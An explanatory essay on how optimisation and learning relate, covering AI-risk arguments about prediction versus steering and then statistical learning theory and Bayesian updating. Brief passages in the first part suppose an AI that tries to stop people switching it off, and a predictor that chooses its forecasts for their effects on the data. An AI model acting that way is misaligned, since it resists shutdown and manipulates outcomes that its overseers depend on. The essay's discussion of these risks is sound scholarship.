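# Optimisation and learning in intelligent agents: one process, two, or an overlap

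## What optimisation and learning are, and why their relation is disputed

Optimisation and learning are two of the processes researchers use to explain intelligent behaviour. People and many machines do both all the time. Optimising means searching a set of options for one that scores well on some objective, as a haulage firm does when it looks for the cheapest delivery schedule. Learning means changing in a lasting way because of experience, so that one knows more or acts better, as a child does after touching a hot stove.

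Engineers, statisticians, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether optimisation and learning are two processes or one. Part of the disagreement is over words, but the answer also affects what we should expect of learners. If learning is a kind of optimisation, then whatever is true of optimisers in general is also true of learners, and the worry that a very strong optimiser will push the world towards its objective at the expense of everything else applies to them too. If learning can occur without optimisation, a system could know nearly everything without pushing the world towards any objective.

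### The parts of each

An optimisation problem has options, an objective and a search. The options are the things one could choose, such as routes, bridge designs or chess moves. The objective gives each option a numerical score. The search looks for an option with a good score, either by trying them all or by a cleverer method. Engineers write the problem as "minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ C", where x is an option, f(x) is its score and the condition on g rules out options that use too much of something, such as money or fuel. To look for the highest score instead of the lowest, they flip the sign of f.

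Learning also has three parts: experience, lasting change and improvement. Growing taller is a lasting change, but it is not learning because experience does not cause it. A loud bang makes an animal jump, but this is not learning because the effect passes. Whether learning requires improvement is disputed. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* includes improvement in its definition: an agent learns when experience lets it do more things, or do them more accurately or faster. The psychologist Jan De Houwer does not. In an interview in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, he defines learning as a change in the way a system responds to its environment. He objects to the common picture of learning as the storage of information, because different systems store information in different ways.

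One reason to keep knowledge in the definition of learning alongside behaviour is that an animal can learn something before its behaviour changes. Tolman and Honzik showed in 1930 that an animal can explore a maze with no food in it, act no differently at the time, and later find food there faster.

Whether learning counts as optimisation depends partly on how learning is defined. Defining it as improvement requires a standard by which the later state is better than the earlier one, and such a standard is close to being an objective. De Houwer's definition does not require one.

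### A clear case at each end

A driver wants to get from town A to town D, and her map shows two other towns, B and C. The roads are A–B (5 km), A–C (3 km), B–C (1 km), B–D (5 km) and C–D (8 km). Four routes avoid visiting any town twice: A–B–D is 10 km, A–C–D is 11, A–B–C–D is 14 and A–C–B–D is 9. She adds up the distances and takes the last. This is optimisation without learning. The map is complete and correct, so driving the roads could teach her nothing, and the answer followed from what she already had. (If she remembers the answer and skips the sums next time, something has changed in her that lasts, and the case is no longer pure.)

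Now suppose a fruit seller records each melon's weight, the pitch of the sound when she taps it, and whether it is ripe when she cuts it open. When a new melon arrives, she finds the record closest to it in weight and pitch and gives the same verdict. Computer scientists call this the nearest-neighbour method. Her guesses will be poor with ten records and usually much better with ten thousand, so she learns. But she learns only by adding records. She searches them for a similar melon when she judges a new one, but she never compares rules for judging melons or scores them to decide which to keep.

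### Terms for what follows

Suppose the driver has lost her map. She must find out about the roads by driving on them, and most of the field's vocabulary fits her situation.

A *model* is a representation from which she can predict what she will observe or what her actions will lead to. In this case, it is some idea of how long each road is. The word often has a narrower sense in machine learning. *Basic Models for Supervised Learning*, a textbook chapter, defines a learned model as a representation of a function from inputs to the quantities one wants to predict. A *loss* is a number that measures how badly a model does. If she expected 6 km and drove 8, her error was 2 km, and squaring it, a common choice, gives a loss of 4. *Generalisation* is doing well on cases outside the experience one learned from. A list of the lengths of roads she has already driven does not generalise, because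 it gives no estimate for any other road.

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every situation. The best policy on this map is to go from A to C, from C to B and from B to D. *Reward* is the number a learner receives after acting and tries to accumulate. Here it is minus the kilometres driven, so the most reward means the least driving. A *value function* estimates the total reward still to come. Under the best policy, it is −5 from B, −6 from C and −9 from A. The driver can choose each road using only these values and the lengths of the roads out of the town she is in. At A, the road to B gives a reward of −5 with −5 still to come, for a total of −10. The road to C gives −3 with −6 still to come, for a total of −9, so she goes to C.

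The last term is the *gradient*. Many models contain adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the gradient is how steeply the loss rises or falls as each one changes. If raising a parameter by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.04, the slope there is 4, and lowering the parameter slightly should reduce the loss. Gradient descent makes small changes like this many times.

### Three positions

The first position is that learning is a kind of optimisation. In the textbook formula, learning means finding the model that best fits the data. The options are models, the objective is the loss, and a procedure such as gradient descent searches the options. This view appeals to people who build learning systems because they define a loss and then run an algorithm that lowers it. *Optimization*, a set of lecture slides from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, lists choosing a control action for a self-driving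 car and choosing parameters for a neural network as two examples of the same kind of problem.

The best-known version of the formula is weaker, though. Domingos, in *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, treats optimisation as one of three parts of learning. Representation determines which models are candidates, evaluation supplies the objective, and optimisation is the search among the candidates. *Optimization for deep learning* (2022), a survey of the theory, likewise treats optimisation as one part of the theory of learning from labelled examples, beside representation and generalisation. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, in a 2015 draft of their textbook chapter *Optimization for Training Deep Models*, distinguish optimisation from learning by what the learner knows. Finding the model with the lowest expected loss would be an optimisation task if we knew how likely every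 possible case was, but it is a learning problem because we have only a sample of cases. They add that the simplest way to turn it back into optimisation is to minimise the average loss on the sample, using the sample in place of the unknown probabilities.

The second position, which appeals to people who analyse real systems, is that the two overlap, each often containing the other. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) distinguishes two things called optimisation. In selection, a process can try many options, score each and output the best. In control, as with a guided missile, the process gets only one path through the world, so every decision along it counts. He then shows how one can contain the other. A chess program is a controller because it has to play each game once, move by move, but it chooses its moves by searching through thousands of possible continuations. Engineers often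 use search to produce a good controller, for instance by training a robot's network in a physics simulation. Some search algorithms also contain a learner, which models how scores vary across the options to decide which option to test next.

Work on "world models", the AI field's name for learned models of an environment, has made learning and optimisation harder to tell apart. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for very different things, and that even a policy can be regarded as implicitly containing a model of the world. But parts that share machinery can still have different jobs. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) strictly separates world models, which are descriptive because they approximate how things change, from planners, which are normative because they choose actions to serve an objective. Developers often train the two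 together, but they can still use a different planner with the same model, and when the system fails they will want to know whether the model was inaccurate or the objective was wrong. These are good practical reasons to keep the division, though they apply less to a policy whose model is only implicit, because it may have no separate part to replace.

On the third position, learning and optimisation differ in what they are for. Philosophers who separate beliefs from desires lean this way, as do some writers on AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the argument in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. There is only one reality to predict and, they argue, roughly one good way to grade a forecast, so two minds with the same information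 will tend to agree more as they get better at predicting. Steering also involves a free choice of destination, and getting better at steering doesn't lead minds to choose the same one. Two generals on opposite sides of a war, for example, may be equally skilled and still have opposing goals.

*IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, rejects the book's conclusions but welcomes its division between prediction and steering. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that defining intelligence as prediction plus steering builds the book's conclusion into the definition. That objection concerns the forecast of catastrophe, and someone who rejects the definition can still think that predicting and steering are different activities.

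### The predictor that steers nothing

Much of the third position's appeal comes from a thought experiment about a predictor as good as the evidence allows, which would learn as well as anything could but seems to optimise nothing. The mathematical version, called Solomonoff induction, starts with every hypothesis that a computer program could express and gives more weight to the shorter programs. It then shifts weight towards the programs whose predictions come true, and forecasts with the weighted mixture. Nobody can build it, because it would need unlimited computing power, but its definition is clear enough to reason about. That definition doesn't rank any state of the world above another, such as sun above rain. To get an agent, theorists have to add a rule for choosing the actions that bring the most expected reward, and the result is called AIXI.

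A defender of the first position can answer that the predictor does score very well on the accuracy of its forecasts. In *Two senses of “optimizer”*, Skalse (2019) says that a system can be an optimiser because it runs an optimisation algorithm or because it systematically pushes its environment in some direction. A program that solves linear programs (problems such as finding the most profitable mix of products under a budget) is an optimiser only in the first sense. Skalse's example of the second sense alone is a simple reinforcement learner that keeps a table of values and updates it after each reward. This is not quite a pure case, since picking the highest entry in a row of the table is itself a very small search. Still, the distinction shows how a predictor might use optimisation to find the best forecasts without pushing its environment in any direction.

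Commenters on the post questioned Skalse's "might". One argued that every program runs on a physical machine and so always acts on its surroundings. Skalse had anticipated much the same objection in the post, where he compares a computer that solves linear programs very fast with one that also tries to stop people from switching it off. The two don't differ in power, and the first might even be the better solver. Another commenter, who said they had little confidence in the idea, described a learner trained to fill in gaps in a fixed set of data. The learner works out that its own operations could affect the data, and starts choosing its predictions for their effects.

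Yudkowsky and Soares themselves do not think the thought experiment shows that a safe, purely predictive superintelligence is possible. They argue that good prediction requires steering. A physicist has to design experiments and change course when the apparatus turns out to need stronger magnets, and even deciding what to think about next is a kind of steering. This seems right about any predictor with limited time and data. It does not apply to the ideal case, because Solomonoff induction considers every hypothesis and so never has to decide which to think about.

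In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system close to a pure predictor. Their "Scientist AI" would generate theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities, but would have no goals in the world. Developers would train it by optimising an objective with a single best solution. Bengio and colleagues warn that some forecasts can make themselves true, as when a published election forecast sways voters. One of their remedies is to ask the system what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect on anything. The paper is a research plan, so it is evidence that serious researchers expect learning to be separable from steering in practice, but not yet evidence that it is.

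### Three questions in one dispute

People who argue about whether learning is optimisation are often answering different questions.

Learning can usually be described as optimisation, and the description assumes little about the mechanism. For any melon already in the fruit seller's notebook, the closest record is its own, so her verdict is right (unless two melons with identical measurements turned out differently). Her loss on past experience is therefore zero, the lowest possible, and one could describe her as having found a best-fitting model although nobody looked for one. A common measure of optimisation also ignores how a result came about. The LessWrong reference entry *Optimization* measures how improbable a result at least that good would be by chance: one that would take a million random tries scores log₂(1,000,000), about 19.9 bits. The calculation needs a set of possibilities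 and a ranking of them. Some people want a stricter descriptive test. According to a reply to the 2026 forum question *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, a system is more of an optimiser the more reliably it reaches the same target from different starting points and past different obstacles.

Whether a learner learns by optimising depends on what happens inside it. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper Demski discusses, reserves the word "optimizer" for systems that search internally through options for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. A bottle cap keeps water in very well but does not qualify, though its designers may have optimised it. By this test, a network being trained by gradient descent learns through optimisation, but the fruit seller does not.

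Two different contrasts tend to get mixed up when people ask whether learning and optimising serve the same aim. The textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* calls the goals of optimisation and deep learning "fundamentally different", because optimisation aims to reduce error on the training data and deep learning aims to reduce error on new cases. Both are aims of prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares instead contrast understanding the world correctly with making it go a certain way. More data narrows the first gap, since a larger sample usually resembles the world more closely, but it doesn't narrow the second, because no number of facts about the roads can settle where a driver should want to go.

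## Learning as finding the model that best fits experience

The argument that learning is a kind of optimisation has three premises:

1. A learner has a set of candidate models.
2. Experience gives each candidate a score.
3. Learning is finding the candidate with the best score.

Learning can be described as an optimisation problem because it has a set of candidate models, a score to rank them and a way to search among them. This argument is harder to apply to Bayesian learners, which keep all the candidates and adjust their weights. The score is the obvious weak point, because the one a learner can compute is not the one that matters. Results in learning theory since about 2011 have also raised problems with the set of candidates.

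### The score we want and the score we have

What we want from a learned model h is a low *true risk*, which is its expected loss on new cases:

R(h) = E[loss(h(x), y)]

Here x is an input, y is the right answer, and E is the average over every case the world might supply, weighted by how likely each case is. Since the learner doesn't know these likelihoods, it has to use the *empirical risk*, the average loss on the m examples it has seen:

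R̂(h) = (1/m) × [loss(h(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) means choosing the candidate with the lowest empirical risk, R̂. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, uses the example of an underwater camera that counts seabass in a river. Each picture has two measurements, the size of the main object and the average brightness, and each candidate model is a curve meant to separate seabass from everything else. The empirical risk is the share of hand-labelled pictures that fall on the wrong side of the curve, and the true risk is the chance that the next picture will fall on the wrong side.

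### Ten points and two curves

Suppose two learners see the inputs 0 to 9, each with a noisy answer. The true answer is twice the input, but a coin toss for each input adds 1 for heads or subtracts 1 for tails. One run of tosses gives the answers 1, 1, 3, 7, 7, 11, 13, 13, 17 and 17. One learner fits a straight line to these points by minimising the average squared error. The other fits a polynomial of degree nine in the same way, and its ten adjustable numbers are enough for it to pass through all ten points exactly.

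| | Straight line | Degree-nine polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error on the ten points | 1.00 | 0 |
| Prediction at 4.5 (truth: 9) | 9.00 | 8.66 |
| Prediction at 0.5 (truth: 1) | 1.05 | 8.74 |
| Prediction at 10 (truth: 20) | 19.93 | 251 |

The polynomial has the lower empirical risk, and its predictions are reasonable in the middle of the range. But they are off by almost 8 near the edge and by 231 one step beyond the data. Statisticians call this *overfitting* because the model has fitted the coin tosses along with the pattern.

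A learner with a perfect score on the sample may predict new cases well or badly. The fruit seller's notebook has zero loss on past melons, and she judges new ones well once she has enough records. Someone else might look up old melons in the same notebook but call every other melon unripe. He also has zero loss on past melons, so we cannot tell the two apart by empirical risk. Sterkenburg discusses a learner like this second person, which the textbook writers Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call Memorize. They doubt that it is a learner at all, because it does not generalise.

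### Where the error comes from

A learner can end up with a bad model because none of its candidates is good, which is approximation error, or because the sample favours the wrong candidate, which is estimation error. Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet added a third part, optimisation error, for searches that stop somewhere other than the lowest empirical risk. Let h* be the candidate with the lowest true risk, ĥ the one with the lowest empirical risk, and h′ the one that the search returns. Then

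R(h′) = R(h*) + [R(ĥ) − R(h*)] + [R(h′) − R(ĥ)]

and the three terms on the right are the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors.

Suppose that new cases use the same ten inputs with fresh coin tosses. The best degree-nine polynomial is then the true line, with zero coefficients on the higher powers. Its true risk is 1, because every toss puts the answer 1 away from the line. The polynomial through all ten points reproduces the old answers. Half the time, the new toss matches the old one and the error is 0. Otherwise the new answer differs from the old one by 2, and the squared error is 4. The true risk of this polynomial is therefore 2, which is 1 more than the line's, so the estimation error is 1.

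Suppose the search had stopped at the best-fitting straight line. That line's true risk is about 1, so the optimisation error is about −1. The unfinished search would have found a better model than a perfect search, which is why engineers often stop training a network when its loss on separate data starts to rise. Bottou and Bousquet gave another reason to tolerate optimisation error. When computing time is short, a rough search using many examples can find a better model than an exact search using few.

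### When a good fit is good evidence

For a single model chosen in advance, the law of large numbers guarantees that the empirical risk approaches the true risk as the sample grows. But a learner that minimises empirical risk chooses its model after seeing the data, and among many candidates some will fit by luck. It therefore needs a stronger guarantee, called *uniform convergence*, that the two risks are close for every candidate at once.

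Suppose that the gap between empirical and true risk is at most 0.03 for every candidate, and that the best candidate has a true risk of 0.10. Its empirical risk is then at most 0.13. ERM selects the candidate with the lowest empirical risk, so the selected candidate's empirical risk is also at most 0.13, and its true risk is at most 0.16. In general, the selected candidate's true risk exceeds the best candidate's by at most twice the maximum gap.

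For yes-or-no questions, a good fit to a large enough random sample is reliable evidence that a model will do well on new cases exactly when the set of candidate models has a finite *VC dimension*. This is the largest number of points, suitably placed, on which the candidates can produce every possible pattern of answers. It is 4 for upright rectangles in a plane but infinite for sine curves, even though each curve has only one adjustable number, because a wave of the right frequency can match any pattern. If the candidates could have matched any answers on the sample, finding one that matches the actual answers is no evidence that it will do well on new cases.

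A set of candidates is *learnable* if some algorithm can get as close as we like to the best candidate's true risk, with as high a probability as we like, from a number of examples that doesn't depend on how likely each case is. Sterkenburg explains that, by the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, a set of candidates for yes-or-no questions is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and ERM can then learn it. The choice between tied candidates matters little in this setting, because all ERM learners need the same number of examples up to a logarithmic factor (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2013, *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle*).

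So for yes-or-no questions, the three premises describe a method that works whenever any method does. The method still needs a restricted set of candidate models, because the set of all possible models is not learnable when there are infinitely many possible inputs. The guarantee is also only relative to the best model in the restricted set, which may still be poor.

### Repairing the objective

The usual reply to overfitting is that the learner optimised the wrong objective. *Regularisation* adds a penalty for complexity to the empirical risk. If the penalty is 0.5 per degree of the polynomial, the straight line scores 1.00 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the degree-nine polynomial scores 0 + 4.5 = 4.5. The line has the lowest score of any degree. But if the penalty is 0.1 per degree, the line scores 1.1 and the degree-nine polynomial scores 0.9, so the size of the penalty needs a justification.

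Structural risk minimisation, a rule due to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, derives the penalty from the theory. One arranges the candidates into a sequence of sets, gives each set a weight so that the weights add up to at most 1, and minimises

R̂(h) + c × √[(VC dimension of h's set − log(weight of the set) − log δ) / m]

where δ is an acceptable probability of failure and c is a constant. The penalty shrinks as the sample grows, so a learner with more data can afford more complex models.

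The set of all polynomial curves for separating seabass from other objects has infinite VC dimension, although the set of curves of each degree has a finite one. Structural risk minimisation still has a guarantee for the whole set, but a weaker one, because the number of examples it needs depends on which curve is best. Sterkenburg proves that plain ERM cannot give even this weaker guarantee for any set of infinite VC dimension.

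The theory's guarantee holds only if the sequence is chosen before the data are seen, but the theory does not specify how to arrange it. Without that requirement, someone could look at the ten points, put the polynomial that fits them into a set of its own, give that set a large weight, and incur almost no penalty. Many sequences can be chosen in advance, and each favours different models, so the learner has to use background knowledge to choose among them.

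A learner can also use held-out data, instead of a penalty, to choose between models from different sets. It fits one model from each set using most of the examples, then picks the fitted model that does best on the rest. This second step is itself ERM, with the fitted models as the candidates. For example, if a new reading at input 10 is 21, the line's squared error is about 1.1 and the polynomial's is 52,900.

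These repairs require little change to the argument. A defender can say that the score in the second premise includes a penalty, or comes partly from held-out examples, and that learning is still a search for the candidate with the best score. This defence assumes that a suitable score always exists.

### When there are many possible answers

A speech recogniser chooses among an enormous number of possible sentences, so theorists also study problems with very many labels, or infinitely many. Daniely and colleagues found that ERM can behave quite differently there. The following story has the same structure as their abstract example. A village may contain a secret society. Every member carries a card listing all the members, and everyone else carries a blank card. A learner sees the cards of some randomly chosen villagers and must predict the cards of the rest. The candidate models are the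 possible membership lists, including an empty one.

The learner knows everything once she has seen a single list. If she has seen only blank cards, a cautious learner concludes that there is no society, while a suspicious one concludes that everyone she has not met is a member. Both conclusions fit her experience perfectly, so both learners are following ERM. The cautious learner does well because, if members make up at least 5% of the people she meets, the chance of meeting none of them in 93 tries is below 1%, however large the village is. If there is no society, the suspicious learner is wrong about everyone she has not met. In an infinite village, no number of meetings guarantees that she does well.

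Regularisation can fix this case, since a penalty on longer lists would make the suspicious learner cautious. *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) constructs a harder case. Suppose the society always contains exactly half the village, and the learner meets only non-members. Any list she chooses must contain half the village. Unless it is close to the true list, it will include many of the non-members she is likely to meet next. A few meetings rule out only a few names, so the number of examples she needs grows with the size of the village.

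She would do far better to predict a blank card for everyone until she sees a list. She knows this model is false, because half the villagers belong to the society. But its predictions are good if she seldom meets members, and if she meets them often, she will soon see a list. Theorists call a learner *proper* if it always picks one of its candidates, and she has to be improper to do well here. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz show that in the limiting case the set of candidates is learnable, but only by an improper learner. Adding a penalty doesn't help, because it only changes which candidate the learner picks.

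A defender of the argument could add the empty list to the candidates. That works in this example, and the successful learner in the proof is an ERM learner for a larger set that includes every possible list. But this changes the first premise, because the candidates are no longer only the models that might be true, and the argument includes no general rule for which false ones to add.

### Scores that depend on the question

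*Local regularisation* keeps the original candidates but replaces the single ranking with scores that can depend on the new case. Asilis, Devic and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Regularization and Optimal Multiclass Learning* as a way to learn when ERM fails. For each new case, the learner looks at the candidates that fit all the training examples and uses the prediction of the one that scores best for that case. Dughmi (2025) explains in *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* that this makes sense because a model may be simple in one region and complicated in another.

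In the half-village problem, a learner using local scores can rank lists that leave out the villager she is judging above lists that include him. If she has seen only blank cards, she will predict a blank for him, and by the same reasoning for everyone else. Each prediction comes from a candidate list that includes half the village, but together the predictions describe the empty list, which is not a candidate.

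Asilis, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problem*, asked whether local regularisation can learn every learnable problem of this kind, and suggested a set of problems it might fail to learn. Jafar, Asilis and Dughmi (2025), in *Local Regularizers Are Not Transductive Learners*, showed that it cannot in the *transductive* setting, where the learner sees a fixed collection of inputs with all the labels but one and has to predict the missing label. They left the question open for the ordinary setting.

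*Local Regularization Does Not Characterize Multiclass PAC Learnability* (Hou, July 2026) gave a negative answer for the ordinary setting too. One learning problem involves chess tournaments in which everyone plays everyone and no game is drawn. The learner has to predict who wins the game between two particular players, without knowing which two. Each example is a full table of results from a new tournament, labelled with the name of that game's winner. This is easy to learn because once two names have appeared as labels, they are the hidden pair, and until then the learner can keep predicting the one name it has seen. It needs at most 106 examples to have a 99% chance of an error rate no higher than 5%, however many players there are.

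A local regulariser has to rank the possible pairs for each table of results before it sees any labels. Its training examples can eliminate pairs but cannot reorder the rest. Suppose that every label so far has been Ann, so that all the surviving pairs include her. To predict Ann again on a new table, the ranking should put pairs in which she won above pairs in which she lost. It should do the same for every other player, because the repeated label could be any of them. Now suppose that in the new table Ann beat Bob, Bob beat Cat and Cat beat Ann. Predicting Ann requires ranking Ann–Bob above Cat–Ann, predicting Cat requires ranking Cat–Ann above Bob–Cat, and predicting Bob requires ranking Bob–Cat above Ann–Bob, so no ranking can meet all three requirements.

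In a random table, a quarter of all trios form a circle like this one. Hou shows that with q players and about log₂(q) examples, some hidden pair leaves the regulariser with an average error of at least 1/(48e), or about 0.8%. This error is small, but no fixed number of examples guarantees a lower one, because the regulariser will always do this badly on some larger tournament.

The paper is a single-author preprint with no peer-reviewed version so far, so some caution is warranted. In its favour, the proof needs only counting and elementary probability, and the result agrees with what Jafar and colleagues had proved for the transductive setting. Hou states that the result doesn't cover scores that may depend on the inputs in the sample, as opposed to their labels.

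### Learning as a matching problem

Optimisation comes back in a different form when one asks what the best possible learner would do. Suppose the fruit seller knows that melons above some weight are ripe (R) and the rest are unripe (U), but not what the weight is. She has three melons in order of weight, and someone hides one of their labels at random. The full list of labels must be UUU, UUR, URR or RRR. Hiding one label can produce nine different partial lists, and six of these have only one possible completion. In the other three she has to choose:

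- UU? could be UUU or UUR.
- U?R could be UUR or URR.
- ?RR could be URR or RRR.

A learning rule for this problem matches each partial list to one of the full lists it could have come from. Suppose she matches UU? to UUU, U?R to UUR and ?RR to URR. Then at least two of the three partial lists of every full list are matched to it, so she is wrong at most a third of the time, whichever full list is the true one. No fixed rule has a lower maximum error rate, because it would have to be right every time. That would take three different partial lists for each of the four full lists, or twelve in total, and there are only nine.

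A careless rule that completes UU? as UUU and U?R as URR is wrong two-thirds of the time when the truth is UUR. Yet its guesses, like those of the good rule, always agree with some candidate that fits every label she can see, so she has no reason, based on empirical risk, to prefer the good rule.

Mathematicians call this a *bipartite matching* problem because the links run only between two groups, here the partial lists and the full ones. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz analysed an algorithm that finds the rule with the fewest mistakes in the worst case. They proved that its error in the transductive setting is at most twice the lowest possible, and used it to build a nearly optimal learner for the ordinary setting. Dughmi sets out the same problem as a matching. In *Is Transductive Learning Equivalent to PAC Learning?*, Dughmi, Kalayci and York (2025) found that the two settings are essentially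 equivalent when some candidate fits the data perfectly. Dughmi notes that the transductive setting may need many more examples when no candidate does.

Few people would run such an algorithm as it stands. Even for yes-or-no questions, the number of full lists can grow like the sample size raised to the power of the VC dimension, so 1,000 examples and a VC dimension of 4 can produce about 42 billion lists. With infinitely many labels, the matching problem may be infinite. Theorists use the algorithm mainly to find out what is possible and to look for simpler methods. For instance, *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) solves a variant of the problem to get a learner that predicts well for several overlapping groups at once.

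Asilis and colleagues also analysed the matching to derive a nearly optimal learner that is closer to ordinary practice. It uses local regularisation, which gives each model a score that depends on the case in hand. A preliminary stage sets these scores using the other inputs the learner has seen, without their labels. This doesn't conflict with Hou's result, which covers only scores fixed before the learner sees any of the sample.

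For yes-or-no questions, then, a learner can safely treat learning as a search through a set of candidate models for the one with the best score. In general, the candidates have to be whole learning rules, each of which fixes a prediction for every sample the learner might see. The second premise also changes, because the matching algorithm chooses its rule before it sees any labels. The labels only determine which of the rule's predictions applies and do not score the candidates.

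A defender of the argument can accept all this and still say that learning is optimisation over rules. But every learner that doesn't choose at random corresponds to some matching, good or bad, including the fruit seller with her notebook and any learner that never compares two models. The matching result shows that the best learning rule solves an optimisation problem, but someone can follow that rule without ever having solved the problem.

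## Updating beliefs as maximising expected accuracy

A Bayesian learner weights the candidate models by her *credences*, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. She updates them by *conditionalisation*, which means that when she learns E, her new credence in any claim equals her earlier credence in that claim on the supposition that E is true.

Suppose she has a coin whose chance of heads is either 0.5 or 0.8, and she thinks the two equally likely. Her credence that the coin is fair and will land heads is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Her credence that it is biased and will land heads is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. When she tosses it and it lands heads, she discards the possibilities in which it landed tails and scales up her credences in the other two so that they add to 1. This gives 0.25/0.65, about 0.385, for the fair coin and 0.40/0.65, about 0.615, for the biased one. Statisticians call her credences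 before the toss the *prior* and her credences after it the *posterior*.

An agent who updates by Bayes' theorem learns by multiplying and dividing, without comparing any options. Still, people who think that learning is optimisation can point out that her posterior minimises a certain quantity, and that her rule has the highest expected accuracy of any she could have planned to follow.

### The posterior as a minimum

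Let q be any way of dividing credence among the hypotheses h, and give it the score

F(q) = Σ q(h) × [−log p(data | h)] + Σ q(h) × log[q(h) / prior(h)]

where Σ means adding up over the hypotheses, and p(data | h), the *likelihood*, is the probability of the observed data if h is true. The first sum is the expected negative log-likelihood. It is small when q favours hypotheses that made the data probable. The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the prior. After one head, some of the scores are:

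| Credence that the coin is biased | Expected negative log-likelihood | Divergence from the prior | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 (the prior) | 0.458 | 0 | 0.458 |
| 0.615 (the posterior) | 0.404 | 0.027 | 0.431 |
| 0.800 | 0.317 | 0.193 | 0.510 |
| 1.000 | 0.223 | 0.693 | 0.916 |

The posterior has the lowest score of all possible credences, not just of these four. Combining the logarithms in the two sums gives

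F(q) = (divergence of q from the posterior) − log 0.65

The 0.65 is the probability she gave to heads before the toss, so it does not depend on q. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q is the posterior, so the minimum is −log 0.65, or 0.431.

Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, trace this result to papers of 1975 by Csiszár and by Donsker and Varadhan. Arnold Zellner rediscovered it in statistics in 1988. Knoblauch and colleagues also point out that without the divergence, the lowest score would go to whoever put all her credence on the best-fitting hypothesis, which is empirical risk minimisation again. The divergence does the same job as the complexity penalties in regularisation. (With reward in place of the fit to data, the same formula describes some policies in reinforcement learning.)

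This objective needs a justification, just as the size of a complexity penalty did. If the learner counted the fit to the data twice, the minimum would move to probabilities of 0.281 for the fair coin and 0.719 for the biased one. Zellner justified Bayes' rule by comparing the information that goes into an update, from the prior and the data, with the information that comes out. He found that only Bayes' rule loses none. On his measure, a learner who kept her prior after seeing the head would lose 0.458 − 0.431 = 0.027 units.

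Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, object that this uniqueness comes from how Zellner chose to measure information. They extend his approach to *possibilities*, which are scores between 0 and 1 for how compatible each hypothesis is with what one knows. The highest possibility is always 1, and the scores need not add up to 1. The only rule that neither loses nor creates information in their sense is to multiply the prior by the likelihood and divide by the largest product. If both coins start with a possibility of 1, then after one head the fair coin has 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the biased one still has 1. When a general loss replaces the likelihood, the rule also includes a number for how strongly the evidence should count, which cannot be determined from the evidence.

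Every updating rule minimises some objective, if only the distance from its own results. Someone who divides his credence equally among the hypotheses, whatever the evidence, minimises the distance from an equal division. An objective therefore supports the claim that learning is optimisation only if we have a reason to care about that objective that doesn't depend on the rule it produces. Accuracy is a good candidate, because most people want their beliefs to be close to the truth.

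### Accuracy as the objective

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, argue that conditionalisation is the updating rule with the best expected results for a believer's knowledge of the world. Applied to accuracy, their argument has three premises:

1. What makes a credence good, as a credence, is its accuracy.
2. The right measure of accuracy is strictly proper.
3. A rational agent chooses the updating rule with the highest expected accuracy.

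A common way to measure inaccuracy is the squared distance from the truth. If the learner's credence that the coin is biased is b, her penalty is (1 − b)² if it is biased and b² if it is fair. A measure is *strictly proper* if anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability expects those credences to do better than any others. The squared penalty passes this test. If she thinks the coin is biased with probability p, the expected penalty for holding credence b is

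p(1 − b)² + (1 − p)b² = p(1 − p) + (b − p)²

which is lowest when b = p. The plain distance from the truth fails the test. With p = 0.615, her expected distance would be 0.615(1 − b) + 0.385b, which is lowest at b = 1, so she would expect to do better by being certain that the coin was biased.

James Joyce defends the second premise by first claiming that any set of credences obeying the laws of probability is the only rational response to some possible evidence. With a measure that isn't strictly proper, someone with that evidence might expect other credences to do at least as well, and could then rationally switch to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) notes that Alan Hájek has criticised this argument and Richard Pettigrew has defended it.

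To apply the third premise, suppose that the learner has not yet tossed the coin and wants a plan. She will adopt credence b that it is biased if she sees heads, and credence c if she sees tails. Her expected penalty is

0.40(1 − b)² + 0.25b² + 0.10(1 − c)² + 0.25c²

where the four weights are her prior credences in the four combinations of coin and result. Only the first two terms contain b. Dividing their weights by 0.65 gives 0.615 and 0.385, her credences on the supposition of heads, so by strict propriety the best b is 0.615. In the same way, the best c is 0.10/0.35, about 0.286. This plan has an expected penalty of 0.225, against 0.25 for ignoring the toss and 0.35 for becoming certain of whichever coin the result favours. The general proof works the same way. One splits the expected penalty into a part for each thing the agent might learn, divides each part by the prior credence in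 that piece of evidence, and applies strict propriety to each.

A similar result holds for people who don't care about truth for its own sake. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018) explain in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* that Peter Brown showed in 1976 that planning to conditionalise also maximises expected practical benefit, whatever decision the agent will face once the evidence is in.

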